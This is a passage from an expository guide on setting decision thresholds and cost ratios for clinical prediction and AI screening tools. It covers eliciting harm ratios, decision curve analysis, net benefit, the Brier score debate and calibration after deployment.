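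Ashour and colleagues calculated these numbers from reported sensitivity and specificity, not from observations in a working department. Where a study gave no prevalence, they assumed one, typically 5% to 10%. They also assumed that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors. This leaves out alert fatigue, so the projection is probably too favorable where staff are already overloaded. A department could check this by running the system for a few weeks and recording how often staff act on correct flags as the total number of flags rises.

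### Asking the experts

The simplest way to get a ratio is to ask a professional how many unnecessary interventions they would accept to find one case. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. At that limit, nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the ratio r is 9 and the threshold is 10%.

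Their urologist also explains why nobody should have a biopsy at a cancer risk below 5%. One reason is that biopsies cause infections in about 4% of men, and the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection. This reasoning gives the right minimum only if an infection does as much harm as a delayed cancer diagnosis. Reasons given for a threshold often imply an unstated cost ratio like this one, and it helps to state it.

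Doctors' answers may also bear little relation to what they do. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied preventive blood thinners for hospital patients, which reduce the risk of clots but can cause bleeding. They asked 214 doctors for the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50, but answers ranged from 1 to 1,000 even without two extreme ones. Using records of 47,889 patients at 10 hospitals, they then compared the threshold implied by the answers with thresholds from other methods.

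| Method | Risk of a clot at which to treat | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' stated limit on patients treated per clot prevented | 5.4% | Under 4% |
| Doctors' prescribing (the risk at which half of patients got the drug) | 1.25% | 26% |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30% |
| Health effects alone, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |

The first figure may be a little high, since dividing 1/50 by the drug's 46% effectiveness gives about 4.3%. Either way, the doctors prescribed the drug at a much lower risk than they said they would. Their prescribing isn't necessarily a better guide to their values, because hospital quality measures have favored these drugs for decades. A threshold based on past prescribing would build any overuse into the new system.

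Researchers sometimes use a standard gamble instead of asking for a number of patients. A person chooses between a guaranteed harm and a gamble that ends in full health or death, and the interviewer changes the odds until the two seem equally good. Someone who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to avoid a false alarm considers the false alarm a thousandth as bad as dying. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* objects that standard gambles are slow and mentally demanding and can bias the answers. It recommends rating scales, which are much easier to use.

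Rating scales have problems too. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who might have tuberculosis despite a negative lab test. On a 10-point scale, the doctors gave a median harm of 9 to leaving a sick patient untreated and 3 to treating a healthy one. The median ratio was 3, which implies treating once the risk of tuberculosis reaches 25%. But the doctors also estimated how often the disease and the treatment kill or disable people, and those estimates gave a ratio of 33 and a threshold of 2.9%. Published data gave a ratio of 16 and a threshold of 5.9%.

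So the same doctors supplied two ratios that differ elevenfold. The scale may explain part of the difference, since whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't express 16 to 1. The calculated ratio isn't clearly right either, because the doctors overestimated deaths from the treatment about eightfold. They were also mostly young, with a median of three years' experience. Still, this is a good reason to distrust a ratio given offhand and to ask for the probabilities behind it.

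### Surveys of patients and the public

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two hypothetical options, and researchers use the choices to work out how much of one thing people would give up for another. Boone, Mallett and colleagues ran one on bowel cancer screening with 75 patients and 50 health professionals, reported in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013). Participants compared a standard scan with an enhanced one that would find one more cancer per 5,000 people. Depending on the question, the enhanced scan would also send between 0 and 4,250 more healthy people for a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel.

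To find one more cancer, the median patient would accept all 4,250 false alarms, and the median professional would accept 1,250. To find one more polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer, the medians were 22 and 6.

There are reasons to doubt that patients meant ratios this large. Participants learned that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 people, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. The standard scan in the survey would miss about one cancer for every 3,160 healthy people with a clear result. That is fewer than 4,250, so the patients' ratio, taken literally, would justify a colonoscopy for everyone, whatever their scan showed, and scanning would be pointless.

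A quarter of participants never switched to the standard scan, however many false alarms the enhanced one produced. Boone and colleagues showed the harms again to people who initially refused to trade, and about a third of them changed their minds. This suggests that some had refused because they hadn't taken in the harms. But it would be wrong to exclude the rest as confused, since some people really do care that much about not missing a cancer. Boone and colleagues used medians, so they could include these people without guessing how high they would go. However, the patients' median of 4,250 was also the largest number on offer, so their true median could be higher.

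Hall and colleagues got far lower numbers from an online experiment with 250 women in England and Wales. The women chose between ovarian cancer screening tests that differed in deaths, false alarms, misses and overdiagnosed cancers, and could also decline screening. On average, they would accept 205 false alarms to avoid one death. About 3% of women with a false alarm would have unnecessary surgery, so they would accept about six unnecessary operations per death avoided.

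People would accept 4,250 false alarms to find one cancer but only 205 to prevent one death, which is odd because preventing a death is surely worth more. The diseases and the follow-up differ, but the study design probably matters too. Boone and colleagues varied one harm against one benefit, while Hall and colleagues showed people four outcomes at once. Their participants came from an online recruitment site, more than half had a university education, and 47% found the task difficult or very difficult.

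Throughout this research, many respondents don't understand the harms they are asked to weigh. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 803 people in which 50% to 57% said they would always take part in screening, even if it led to six overdiagnosed cancers for each death avoided, but only 33% could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis. In two British surveys covered by *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, 29% and 53% of people had heard of overdiagnosis. A clinic that runs its own survey should test whether people understand the harms before it uses their answers.

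### Putting a price on health

Health economists calculate the ratio from its parts. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and choose an amount of money that a QALY is worth. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the two sides of the calculation:

benefit of treating a sick person = (value of a QALY × QALYs gained) − cost of treatment

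harm of treating a healthy person = (value of a QALY × QALYs lost) + cost of treatment

The cost ratio, r, is the benefit of treating a sick person divided by the harm of treating a healthy one, with the price of treatment counted in both. Suppose treatment costs $2,000, gives a sick person 0.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and takes 0.01 from a healthy person. If a QALY is worth $100,000, the benefit is $48,000 and the harm is $3,000, so r is 16. If a QALY is worth $50,000, r falls to 9.2. If we ignore the price of treatment, r is 0.5/0.01, or 50.

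The clot study shows the same thing with real data. In Mittman and colleagues' model, the risk threshold for giving the drug is 1% at $100,000 per QALY and 0.3% if cost is ignored. The lower threshold includes every patient. Treating everyone instead of using a 0.9% threshold would mean treating 1,035 more patients to prevent one more clot or major bleed.

This method forces people to state their assumptions, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see how the result changes. But the method requires many assumptions. Mittman and colleagues warn that doctors are less likely to follow a model whose workings they don't know or trust, and that such models are often better for understanding a problem than for setting an exact threshold.

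### Deciding together

None of these methods settles whose answers to use or what to do when they conflict, so people often have to discuss it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the threshold with clinical experts and patient focus groups before testing whether the model is useful. Otherwise it's tempting to pick whichever threshold makes the model look good.

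Developers often skip listing the harms and agreeing on a cost ratio. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained models to detect opioid misuse and counted a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. They argue well that misses are worse, but they don't derive the number 3 from anybody's judgment. To show how experts might weigh different measures of performance, they invented five experts, including a primary care physician and a patient advocate. For one model they then chose the threshold that maximized the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that does not use the 3-to-1 ratio, so even a well-chosen ratio would not have guided that choice.

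*Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009), by the statistician and criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues, describes how Philadelphia's probation agency chose a cost ratio. Berk's team used more than 60,000 of the agency's cases to forecast which people on probation or parole would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, so that the agency could concentrate supervision and services on them. Agency officials had to decide how many people they would wrongly treat as dangerous to avoid overlooking one who was. They settled on about 10 to 1, and Berk's team built that ratio into the model's training.

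The officials had to make a judgment that is usually hidden in risk tools, and they made it about a specific action, closer supervision. Supervision burdens someone who was never going to hurt anybody, but much less than prison would, so the 10-to-1 ratio would no longer apply if a judge used the same forecasts to decide on prison sentences. People on probation, who would bear the burden of false alarms, didn't set the ratio.

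Police in Durham, England, made a similar choice with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which forecast whether a person under arrest would commit a serious offense, a lesser one or none over the next two years. Marion Oswald and colleagues describe the tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (2018). Its developers distinguished "cautious" errors, which overestimate a person's risk, from "dangerous" errors, which underestimate it, and deliberately built the tool to make more of the cautious kind. But these errors are cautious only from the police's point of view. People with a moderate forecast could qualify for a rehabilitation program instead of prosecution, so someone wrongly rated high risk could lose that chance.

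Trauma care professionals have agreed that over-triage, sending someone with minor injuries to a major trauma center, is preferable to under-triage, failing to send someone with severe injuries. The American College of Surgeons has long advised keeping under-triage below 5% while accepting over-triage of 25% to 35%.

Rates of 35% over-triage and 5% under-triage don't imply a cost ratio of 7, because the two rates can apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people have severe injuries, and each rate is a share of its own group. Then 5% under-triage is 5 people and 35% over-triage is 315, or 63 false alarms per miss. The cost ratio r isn't 63 either, because r depends on how many extra false alarms it would take to avoid one more miss. Trauma systems also calculate the rates in different ways, so anyone comparing two systems should check their definitions first.

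AI triage tools in primary care don't consistently have this tilt toward over-triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies in which under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. One tool under-triaged 11% of assessments and over-triaged only 8%, although none of the under-triaged cases involved life-threatening symptoms. Primary care patients are much less sick than trauma patients, so the surgeons' targets don't apply directly. But someone should have decided that more under-triage than over-triage was the right balance for that tool, and it isn't obvious that anyone did.

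### Working with a range

Patients and clinicians in the bowel cancer survey differed by a factor of more than three, and both groups have good reasons for their view. Professionals have seen what unnecessary procedures do to people. Patients would have to live with either mistake, and they were willing to pay more than professionals for a better cancer test, despite much lower incomes. More survey data won't settle which group should have the final say, because that is a question of authority.

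People often don't need to agree on an exact value of r, because the decision comes out the same either way. The screening clinic should choose setting A if r is above 19.6 and setting B if it is below. If its patients put r at 4,250 and its doctors at 1,250, both values favor setting A. If everyone's answers fall between 5 and 15, the clinic should choose setting B. It needs to keep discussing r only if the answers fall on both sides of 19.6, say from 10 to 40, and then it only has to settle whether r is above or below 19.6.

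Vickers and colleagues recommend a range for this reason. It is much easier to identify clearly unreasonable values than to find the correct one. Their urologist thinks some colleagues would do a biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%, some older patients might want to wait until 15%, and hardly anyone would refuse one above 20%. A range from 5% to 20% therefore covers every reasonable view, which corresponds to values of r from 19 down to 4.

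A narrow range of thresholds can still matter a great deal when many people are close to it. Most of the thresholds in the clot study were between 0.9% and 1.5%, but 35% of patients were at or above 0.9% and only 19% were at or above 1.5%. Choosing one end of the range over the other would therefore change whether about one patient in six counted as high risk.

### Stricter limits for AI than for people

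People sometimes want an AI system to make fewer mistakes than the humans it would assist or replace. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal 2022 poll that asked 44 staff in a Danish radiology department what error rate they would accept from radiologists and from AI in assessing knee arthritis. The average answers were 11.3% for radiologists and 6.8% for AI. The poll was small and included secretaries and administrative staff. It also asked about mistakes in general, so it is unclear whether respondents had misses or false alarms in mind.

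In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more forgiving of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by AI. They felt that making mistakes is human, but most expected healthcare technology to work without errors and saw little reason to introduce it otherwise.

This double standard may be weaker than it looks. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked people with an eye disease to rank ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and a second check of the result mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Yet some of them wrote in their comments that nobody should use AI for this. People seem to object to AI errors more when asked about them directly than when they have to weigh them against other things they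 care about.

The case against a stricter standard for AI is that a missed tumor does the same harm whether a radiologist or an AI system missed it. Suppose radiologists got 10% of knee assessments wrong and an AI system got 8% wrong. A department that applied the averages from the Danish poll would accept the radiologists and reject the AI, so two more patients in every hundred would get a wrong result, with no obvious benefit to them.

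Two of the Swedish women made a better argument for caution. A radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, while a fault in an AI system can affect every scan it reads. An average error rate doesn't show this difference. Two systems could each miss 20 of the clinic's 200 sick people, one roughly at random and the other because it fails on images from a particular scanner. The second is more dangerous, since every hospital with that scanner would have the same problem and might not notice for months. Testing the system on each type of scanner, or having someone else check its results, addresses the fault more directly than requiring a lower average error rate, which a system could meet while still failing on that scanner.

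Distrust can also cause harms that belong on the list. Suppose the clinic's AI finds 90% of cancers and human readers find 85%, but a tenth of the people invited stay home because they don't want AI to read their scans. The AI would then find 162 of the 200 sick people, and the human readers would find 170. The clinic would have good reason to keep the human readers for now, even though the AI is better at reading scans, but that reason would disappear if using AI didn't reduce attendance.

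## Checking whether the system is worth using at that threshold

Choosing the right threshold doesn't guarantee that the system is worth using. At some cost ratios the clinic would do better to examine everybody, and at others to examine nobody. Neither policy needs a scan or an AI. In medicine, the standard way to check is decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They first applied it to prostate cancer surgery, where the surgeon has to decide whether to remove the seminal vesicles, two glands beside the prostate, before anyone knows whether the cancer has reached them. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains that surgeons leave the tips of the glands in place when the risk looks low, to protect the patient's continence, but that the cancer may return if it had already spread there.

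### Net benefit

The calculation measures how much better a policy is than flagging nobody. Each sick person the system flags avoids the cost of a miss, C_miss, and each healthy person it flags adds the cost of a false alarm, C_FA. If TP is the number of sick people flagged (true positives), FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people screened, the gain per person is

(TP × C_miss − FP × C_FA) / n

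Dividing by C_miss changes the unit to one sick person found. The weight on false alarms becomes C_FA / C_miss, or 1/r. Since the threshold p is 1 / (1 + r), that weight also equals p / (1 − p), the odds at the threshold. The result is the net benefit:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p)

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody finds every sick person but raises a false alarm for every healthy one, so its net benefit is prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × p / (1 − p). A system is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both of these.

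We can treat settings A and B as two yes/no tests in the calculation. Each setting flags the same cases as r changes, and only the weight on false alarms changes.

| Net benefit | r = 50 (threshold 2.0%) | r = 9 (threshold 10%) | r = 4 (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.0160 | 0.0071 | −0.0065 |
| Setting B | 0.0136 | 0.0118 | 0.0091 |
| Flag everybody | 0.0004 | −0.0889 | −0.2250 |
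| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers look tiny because at most 2% of the people screened can benefit, so they are easier to read per 10,000 people screened. At r = 50, setting A is worth as much as finding 160 sick people with no false alarms, and setting B is worth 136, so A is ahead by 24. At r = 9, A is worth 71 and B is worth 118, so B is ahead by 47. Examining everybody at r = 9 does as much harm, on balance, as missing 889 sick people.

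Net benefit ranks settings A and B in the same order as their total costs did, and the order still switches at r = 19.6. Unlike the total costs, net benefit also shows how each setting compares with no screening. At r = 4, setting A is worse than no screening.

When the usual practice is to act on everybody, it is often more natural to count the false alarms avoided. At r = 50, setting A spares 8,820 healthy people an examination they would have if the clinic examined everyone, but it misses 20 sick people, who count as much as 1,000 false alarms. On balance, it is worth 7,820 avoided examinations. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recommend this count for prostate biopsies, which urologists routinely do on every man with a raised blood level of the protein prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Counting this way doesn't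 change which policy comes out best.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each system and one for each default. The highest line at a given threshold is the best option there. For the clinic, flagging everybody is best below about 0.2%, setting A from there to 4.85%, setting B from 4.85% to about 42%, and flagging nobody above that.

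Many people find decision curves confusing. The step-by-step guide mentions speakers at meetings who showed one and then admitted that they didn't understand it. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) explains them in more familiar terms. A system beats flagging nobody exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and it beats flagging everybody exactly when the share of sick people among those it doesn't flag is below the threshold.

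Under setting A, about 16% of flagged people and 0.23% of unflagged people are sick. If the clinic's threshold is 10%, the flagged group is risky enough to examine and the unflagged group is safe enough to leave alone, so A passes both tests. If the threshold is 20%, A fails because the flagged group isn't risky enough to examine.

Hoessly also rewrites net benefit as

NB = share of people flagged × (positive predictive value − p) / (1 − p)

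At a threshold of 10%, setting A flags 11.6% of people, and their risk is 5.5 percentage points above the threshold. Setting B flags only 3.4% of people, but their risk is 31.7 points above the threshold, so B has the higher net benefit.

The same reasoning explains an example from Vickers and colleagues' paper on net benefit. They imagine 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with cancer, so using it to decide whom to biopsy would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss 3 cancers. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.167 and using the marker has a net benefit of 0.164. The marker does worse because 3 of the 28 men it would spare have cancer, and that risk of 10.7% is high enough to justify a biopsy for all 28. At a threshold of 20%, the marker does better, at 0.095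 against 0.063. A urologist couldn't have worked this out from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

Established systems can fail too. Vickers and colleagues describe a test of two heart disease risk models on British patients. At one widely used threshold, the long-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less, while the newer QRISK model, built on British data, was useful.

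The step-by-step guide and Hoessly disagree somewhat about how to treat small differences between lines. The guide applies classical decision theory, in which the best choice is the option with the highest expected value, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. For example, someone who has to catch one of two buses should take the one that has been faster on average. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty anyway, because the net benefit in any one dataset is partly due to chance. Both can be right, because a clinic that must choose today should choose the option with the higher line, while one that could wait six months for more data needs to know how likely that data is to reverse the order of the lines.

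### Common errors

*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) counts more than 1,500 papers from 2022 that mention the method in their abstracts. The most basic error is failing to state what decision the system would inform. Nobody can judge which thresholds make sense without knowing whether a high score leads to a biopsy, an operation or a phone call. Capogrosso (2019), in *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors*, found that 19% of studies did not clearly report the decision.

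Researchers also often plot every threshold from 0% to 100% and report that their model is useful "over a wide range". Most of that range may be irrelevant. No reasonable patient would insist on an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so performing well at that threshold doesn't make a model more useful. Plotting a wide range is fine if the researchers choose the relevant part beforehand. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but bases its conclusions only on 5% to 30%, a range chosen in advance for the decision to send a cell sample for expert review or further tissue tests.

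**Choosing the threshold from the curve.** This error reverses the method, which is to set the threshold from the harms and then use the curve to check whether the system is useful there. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the reasonable thresholds as those at which the model beats both defaults, a test that any model would pass if it were useful at any threshold. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports that net benefit was best at a threshold of about 50% and concludes that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. But 50% is the right threshold only if a missed liver metastasis and a false alarm are equally harmful, and the height of the curve isn't evidence that they are.

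The threshold at which a system has its biggest lead over the default policies depends mostly on how common the disease is. Below the prevalence, the better default is flagging everybody, and raising the threshold lowers its net benefit more than the system's, so the lead grows. Above the prevalence, the better default is flagging nobody, whose net benefit stays at zero while the system's falls, so the lead shrinks. The screening clinic would find the biggest lead at a threshold of 2%, the disease's prevalence, whether the disease was lethal or trivial.

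The retinopathy study chose its final threshold using Youden's index, a popular rule that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. The rule has a similar flaw. In the screening clinic, one percentage point of sensitivity is 2 sick people and one percentage point of specificity is 98 healthy people. Because the rule weights these points equally, it counts a miss as being as bad as 49 false alarms, again only because of the prevalence.

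**Testing on the wrong data.** Researchers should calculate net benefit, like the threshold, on cases the model wasn't trained on, or correct for the overly favorable result that training cases give. Among the studies in Capogrosso's review that made such a correction, 61% didn't make clear whether they had also applied it to the decision curve. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008), Vickers, Cronin and colleagues found in simulations that the best correction was repeated tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after building it on the other nine.

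Net benefit also depends on prevalence. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports a favorable curve for thresholds from 10% to 60%. But it warns that the result is inflated because 33.8% of the people in the study had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% in real emergency departments. If 33.8% of the people in the screening clinic's data were sick, setting A would appear to beat the better default at r = 9 by 0.032 instead of 0.007.

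The basic net benefit formula treats the test itself as free and harmless. To include its harm, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. Their example is a model that needs an MRI scan. If the answer is 30 scans, the harm of each is 1/30, or 0.033, which they subtract from the model's net benefit at every threshold. The default strategies don't need the scan, so their net benefit stays the same.

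This could easily determine whether the clinic should use the system. Suppose its doctors would do up to 100 perfect scans to find one sick person, so the test harm is 0.01. At r = 50, setting A would still be worth 60 sick people found per 10,000, down from 160. At r = 9, setting B would be worth only 18, and setting A would be worse than nothing. If the doctors would do no more than 60 scans to find one sick person, neither setting would be worth using at either ratio.

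### The dispute over the Brier score

A decision curve compares systems at one threshold at a time, but researchers often want a single number. They commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the score is strictly proper, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the predictions equal the true probabilities. Good ranking and good calibration therefore both improve the score.

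In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue against choosing diagnostic tests by their Brier scores. They consider a disease that affects 20% of patients, is deadly if missed and can be cured by a fairly harmless treatment. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and another has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

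| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 5% threshold (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.1386 | 0.1689 |
| Specific test | 0.1169 | 0.0979 |
| Treat everybody | 0.8000 | 0.1579 |
| Treat nobody | 0.2000 | 0 |

The Brier score favors the specific test, which misses half of the patients with a deadly disease. It also ranks treating everybody last, although that would be better than using the specific test. The same problem appears with poorly calibrated models. A model that overestimates everyone's risk has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates it (0.1708 against 0.1540), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.1583 against 0.1483). *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) describes a similar problem in a cancer example, where the F1 score favors a test with higher specificity although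 sensitivity matters more.

Flores and colleagues reply that the Brier score measures the harm of decisions, but over the wrong range of thresholds. Suppose that at threshold p the harm of a false alarm is 2p and the harm of a miss is 2(1 − p), so that they add up to 2 and their ratio fits the threshold. The average harm per case over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, weighted equally, is then exactly the Brier score. Half of the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. If the reasonable thresholds for a biopsy run from 5% to 20%, 85% of the weight falls outside that range.

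Their remedy is to average only over a plausible range, from a to b. Any prediction below a becomes a, and any prediction above b becomes b. This loses nothing, because a person with a 60% risk gets the same decision as a person with a 20% risk at every threshold from 5% to 20%. The outcomes, 0 and 1, also become a and b in the last term of the formula, which removes the part of the squared error that even perfect predictions would have:

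bounded Brier score = [average of (outcome − limited prediction)² − average of (outcome − limited outcome)²] / (b − a)

Over a range of 5% to 20%, this formula gives 0.118 for Assel and colleagues' sensitive test and 0.160 for their specific one, so the sensitive test now scores better. Flores and colleagues reran the original comparison and found that their bounded score ranked the options in much the same order as net benefit did at the 5% threshold.

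The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Assel and colleagues say they use the Brier score themselves early in building models, and accept that a version that weights the two kinds of mistake differently might work well. Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary score averages over implausible thresholds. Both approaches need someone to supply a plausible range of thresholds first. A hospital shouldn't use the ordinary Brier score to choose a system, but the bounded version is a reasonable summary when people agree on a range and not on a single threshold.

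### Averaging when the curves cross

If one system has the highest net benefit at every plausible threshold, you can choose it without averaging net benefit across thresholds. The choice is harder when the net benefit lines cross, as they do for settings A and B.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, approach this by comparing decision curves with cost curves, which computer scientists developed separately. A cost curve plots the harm of a system's mistakes, so lower is better. One type, the Brier curve, takes the scores at face value and sets the threshold directly from the costs, and the area under it is the Brier score. Millard and colleagues prove that at any single threshold

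NB = prevalence − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − p))

where Brier loss is the height of the Brier curve. The two methods therefore always choose the same system at a given threshold. At r = 9, for example, setting A has a loss of 0.0232 and setting B a loss of 0.0147, and the formula turns these back into net benefits of 0.0071 and 0.0118.

Cost curves also have a line showing the lowest loss the system could reach with the best cutoff at each cost ratio. The gap between that line and the Brier curve is the loss caused by poor calibration. Millard and colleagues recommend adding the equivalent line to decision curves, so that a hospital can see whether a disappointing system needs recalibrating or replacing.

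Net benefit and the Brier curve can disagree when averaged over several thresholds because they make different assumptions about harm. Net benefit keeps the harm of a miss constant and lets the harm of a false alarm grow with the threshold, while the Brier curve keeps the sum of the two harms constant. Neither assumption has to be true. In prostate screening, older men may need a higher threshold both because they have fewer years to gain from an early diagnosis and because a biopsy is riskier for them. The harm of a miss then falls as the harm of a false alarm rises, which is closer to the Brier curve's assumption, but there is no reason to expect the two harms to add up to the same amount at every age.

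The average also depends on how much weight each threshold gets. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plain average treats all thresholds in the range as equally popular, although most clinicians probably prefer those near the middle. The paper instead weights each threshold by how many clinicians would choose it.

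Suppose the clinic's staff agree only that r is between 9 and 49, which means a threshold between 10% and 2%. If every threshold in that range is equally likely, setting B comes out ahead by an average of about 11 sick people found per 10,000. If every value of r is equally likely, setting A comes out ahead by about 7. Both assumptions sound neutral, so a software default could end up deciding between A and B.

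### When the number of flags is fixed

All these measures assume that the clinic can decide about each person separately, which it can't do when it has a fixed quota of flags. According to Flores and colleagues, the right measure depends on which situation applies and on how much people know in advance.

| | Threshold or quota known | Threshold or quota uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Net benefit | Brier score or log loss, over a plausible range |
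| Fixed quota of flags | Share of flags that are correct | AUC-ROC |

If the clinic can examine exactly 336 people, the better system is the one that gives more of its 336 highest scores to sick people. The cost ratio no longer affects the comparison, because every extra sick person on the list replaces a healthy one. Calibration doesn't affect it either, since only the order of the scores matters.

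A quota makes the cost ratio irrelevant only if there are enough people worth flagging to fill it. If only 200 people are above its threshold, the clinic shouldn't examine another 136 to fill the remaining places.

AUC-ROC suits cases where the quota varies, such as a model that many hospitals with different numbers of intensive care beds will use. Flores and colleagues object that researchers also use it for separate decisions. There, the weight on each cost ratio depends on the spread of the model's own scores, so two models used for the same decision get different weights. How bad it is to miss a cancer shouldn't depend on which model a hospital is testing.

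### What a favorable curve can't show

The unit of net benefit is one sick person found, which may be worth more for some people than for others. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with two groups of 100,000 people, half of whom are sick. On a 100-point scale of quality of life, treating a sick person adds 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second, and treating a healthy person subtracts 4 points in the first and 3 in the second. In both groups, the benefit of treating a sick person is 15 times the harm of treating a healthy one, so they share a threshold of 6.25%.

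Compared with treating everybody, the model in their example spares 49,000 healthy people in each group from treatment but misses 5,000 sick people in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Its net benefit over the whole population is higher (0.4693 against 0.4667). But the first group loses 104,000 points and the second gains 102,000, so the model does slightly more harm than good.

This reversal can't happen if the model beats the alternative in every group, so checking each group separately is a good safeguard. Wang and colleagues did this for SCORE2, a European model of heart disease risk, at a 3% threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering treatment. For women, using the model was better than treating everybody, but for men it wasn't. The model was better overall, but that result would reverse if the treatment worked more than 2.16 times as well in men as in women. Trial evidence puts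 the ratio at about 1.87, so the result narrowly holds.

Net benefit also assumes that people act on the output. Vickers and colleagues give the example of an anxious doctor who orders a biopsy even though the predicted risk is low. Overloaded staff may instead ignore flags. If they follow up only 75% of setting A's flags, as in the earlier alert fatigue example, A's net benefit at r = 50 falls from 0.0160 to 0.0120, below setting B's 0.0136. A curve drawn from the system's flags alone would still show A ahead. Because practice can depart from the predictions, Vickers and colleagues suggest that it can sometimes be useful to also study how a model affects decisions and patients.

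Even if everyone follows the system, patients may not do better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can predict well after a hospital adopts it and still make outcomes worse, which they call a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a hospital stops offering an aggressive treatment to patients whom a model gives little chance of survival. Some who would have lived with the treatment now die, and their deaths make the model look accurate. Anyone who drew a decision curve from those records would count these patients as correct predictions. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the model.

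## Keeping the threshold valid after deployment

The clinic judges missing a sick patient to be 19 times as harmful as examining a healthy one, so it flags everyone who scores 5% or higher. That rule is right only if about 5 in every 100 people who score 5% are sick. If only 2 in 100 are, the clinic will examine people unnecessarily, even though it weighed the harms correctly. Scores can be wrong from the first day, because the developer calibrated them on a different group of patients, or become wrong later as patients, scanners and software change.

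Molas (2026) explains in *Jev can't be calibrated* that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mixes of email. A filter that gives the same message the same probability at both companies may be calibrated for one but not the other.

### How scores go wrong

Scores can have the wrong level (too high or too low on average) or the wrong spread (too extreme or too moderate). Statisticians measure the spread with the calibration slope, by fitting the log-odds of the real outcome to the log-odds of the score. A slope of 1 is right, a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

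For a clinic with r = 19 and a 5% cutoff, each fault has the same effect as using the wrong cost ratio.

| Fault in the scores | Real risk of a person who scores 5% | Cost ratio this amounts to | What the clinic gets more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 | – |
| Too high (odds doubled) | 2.6% | 38 | False alarms |
| Too low (odds halved) | 9.5% | 9.5 | Misses |
| Too moderate (slope 1.5) | 1.2% | 83 | False alarms |
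| Too extreme (slope 0.67) | 12.3% | 7.1 | Misses |

The last two rows would swap their effects at a cutoff above 50%.

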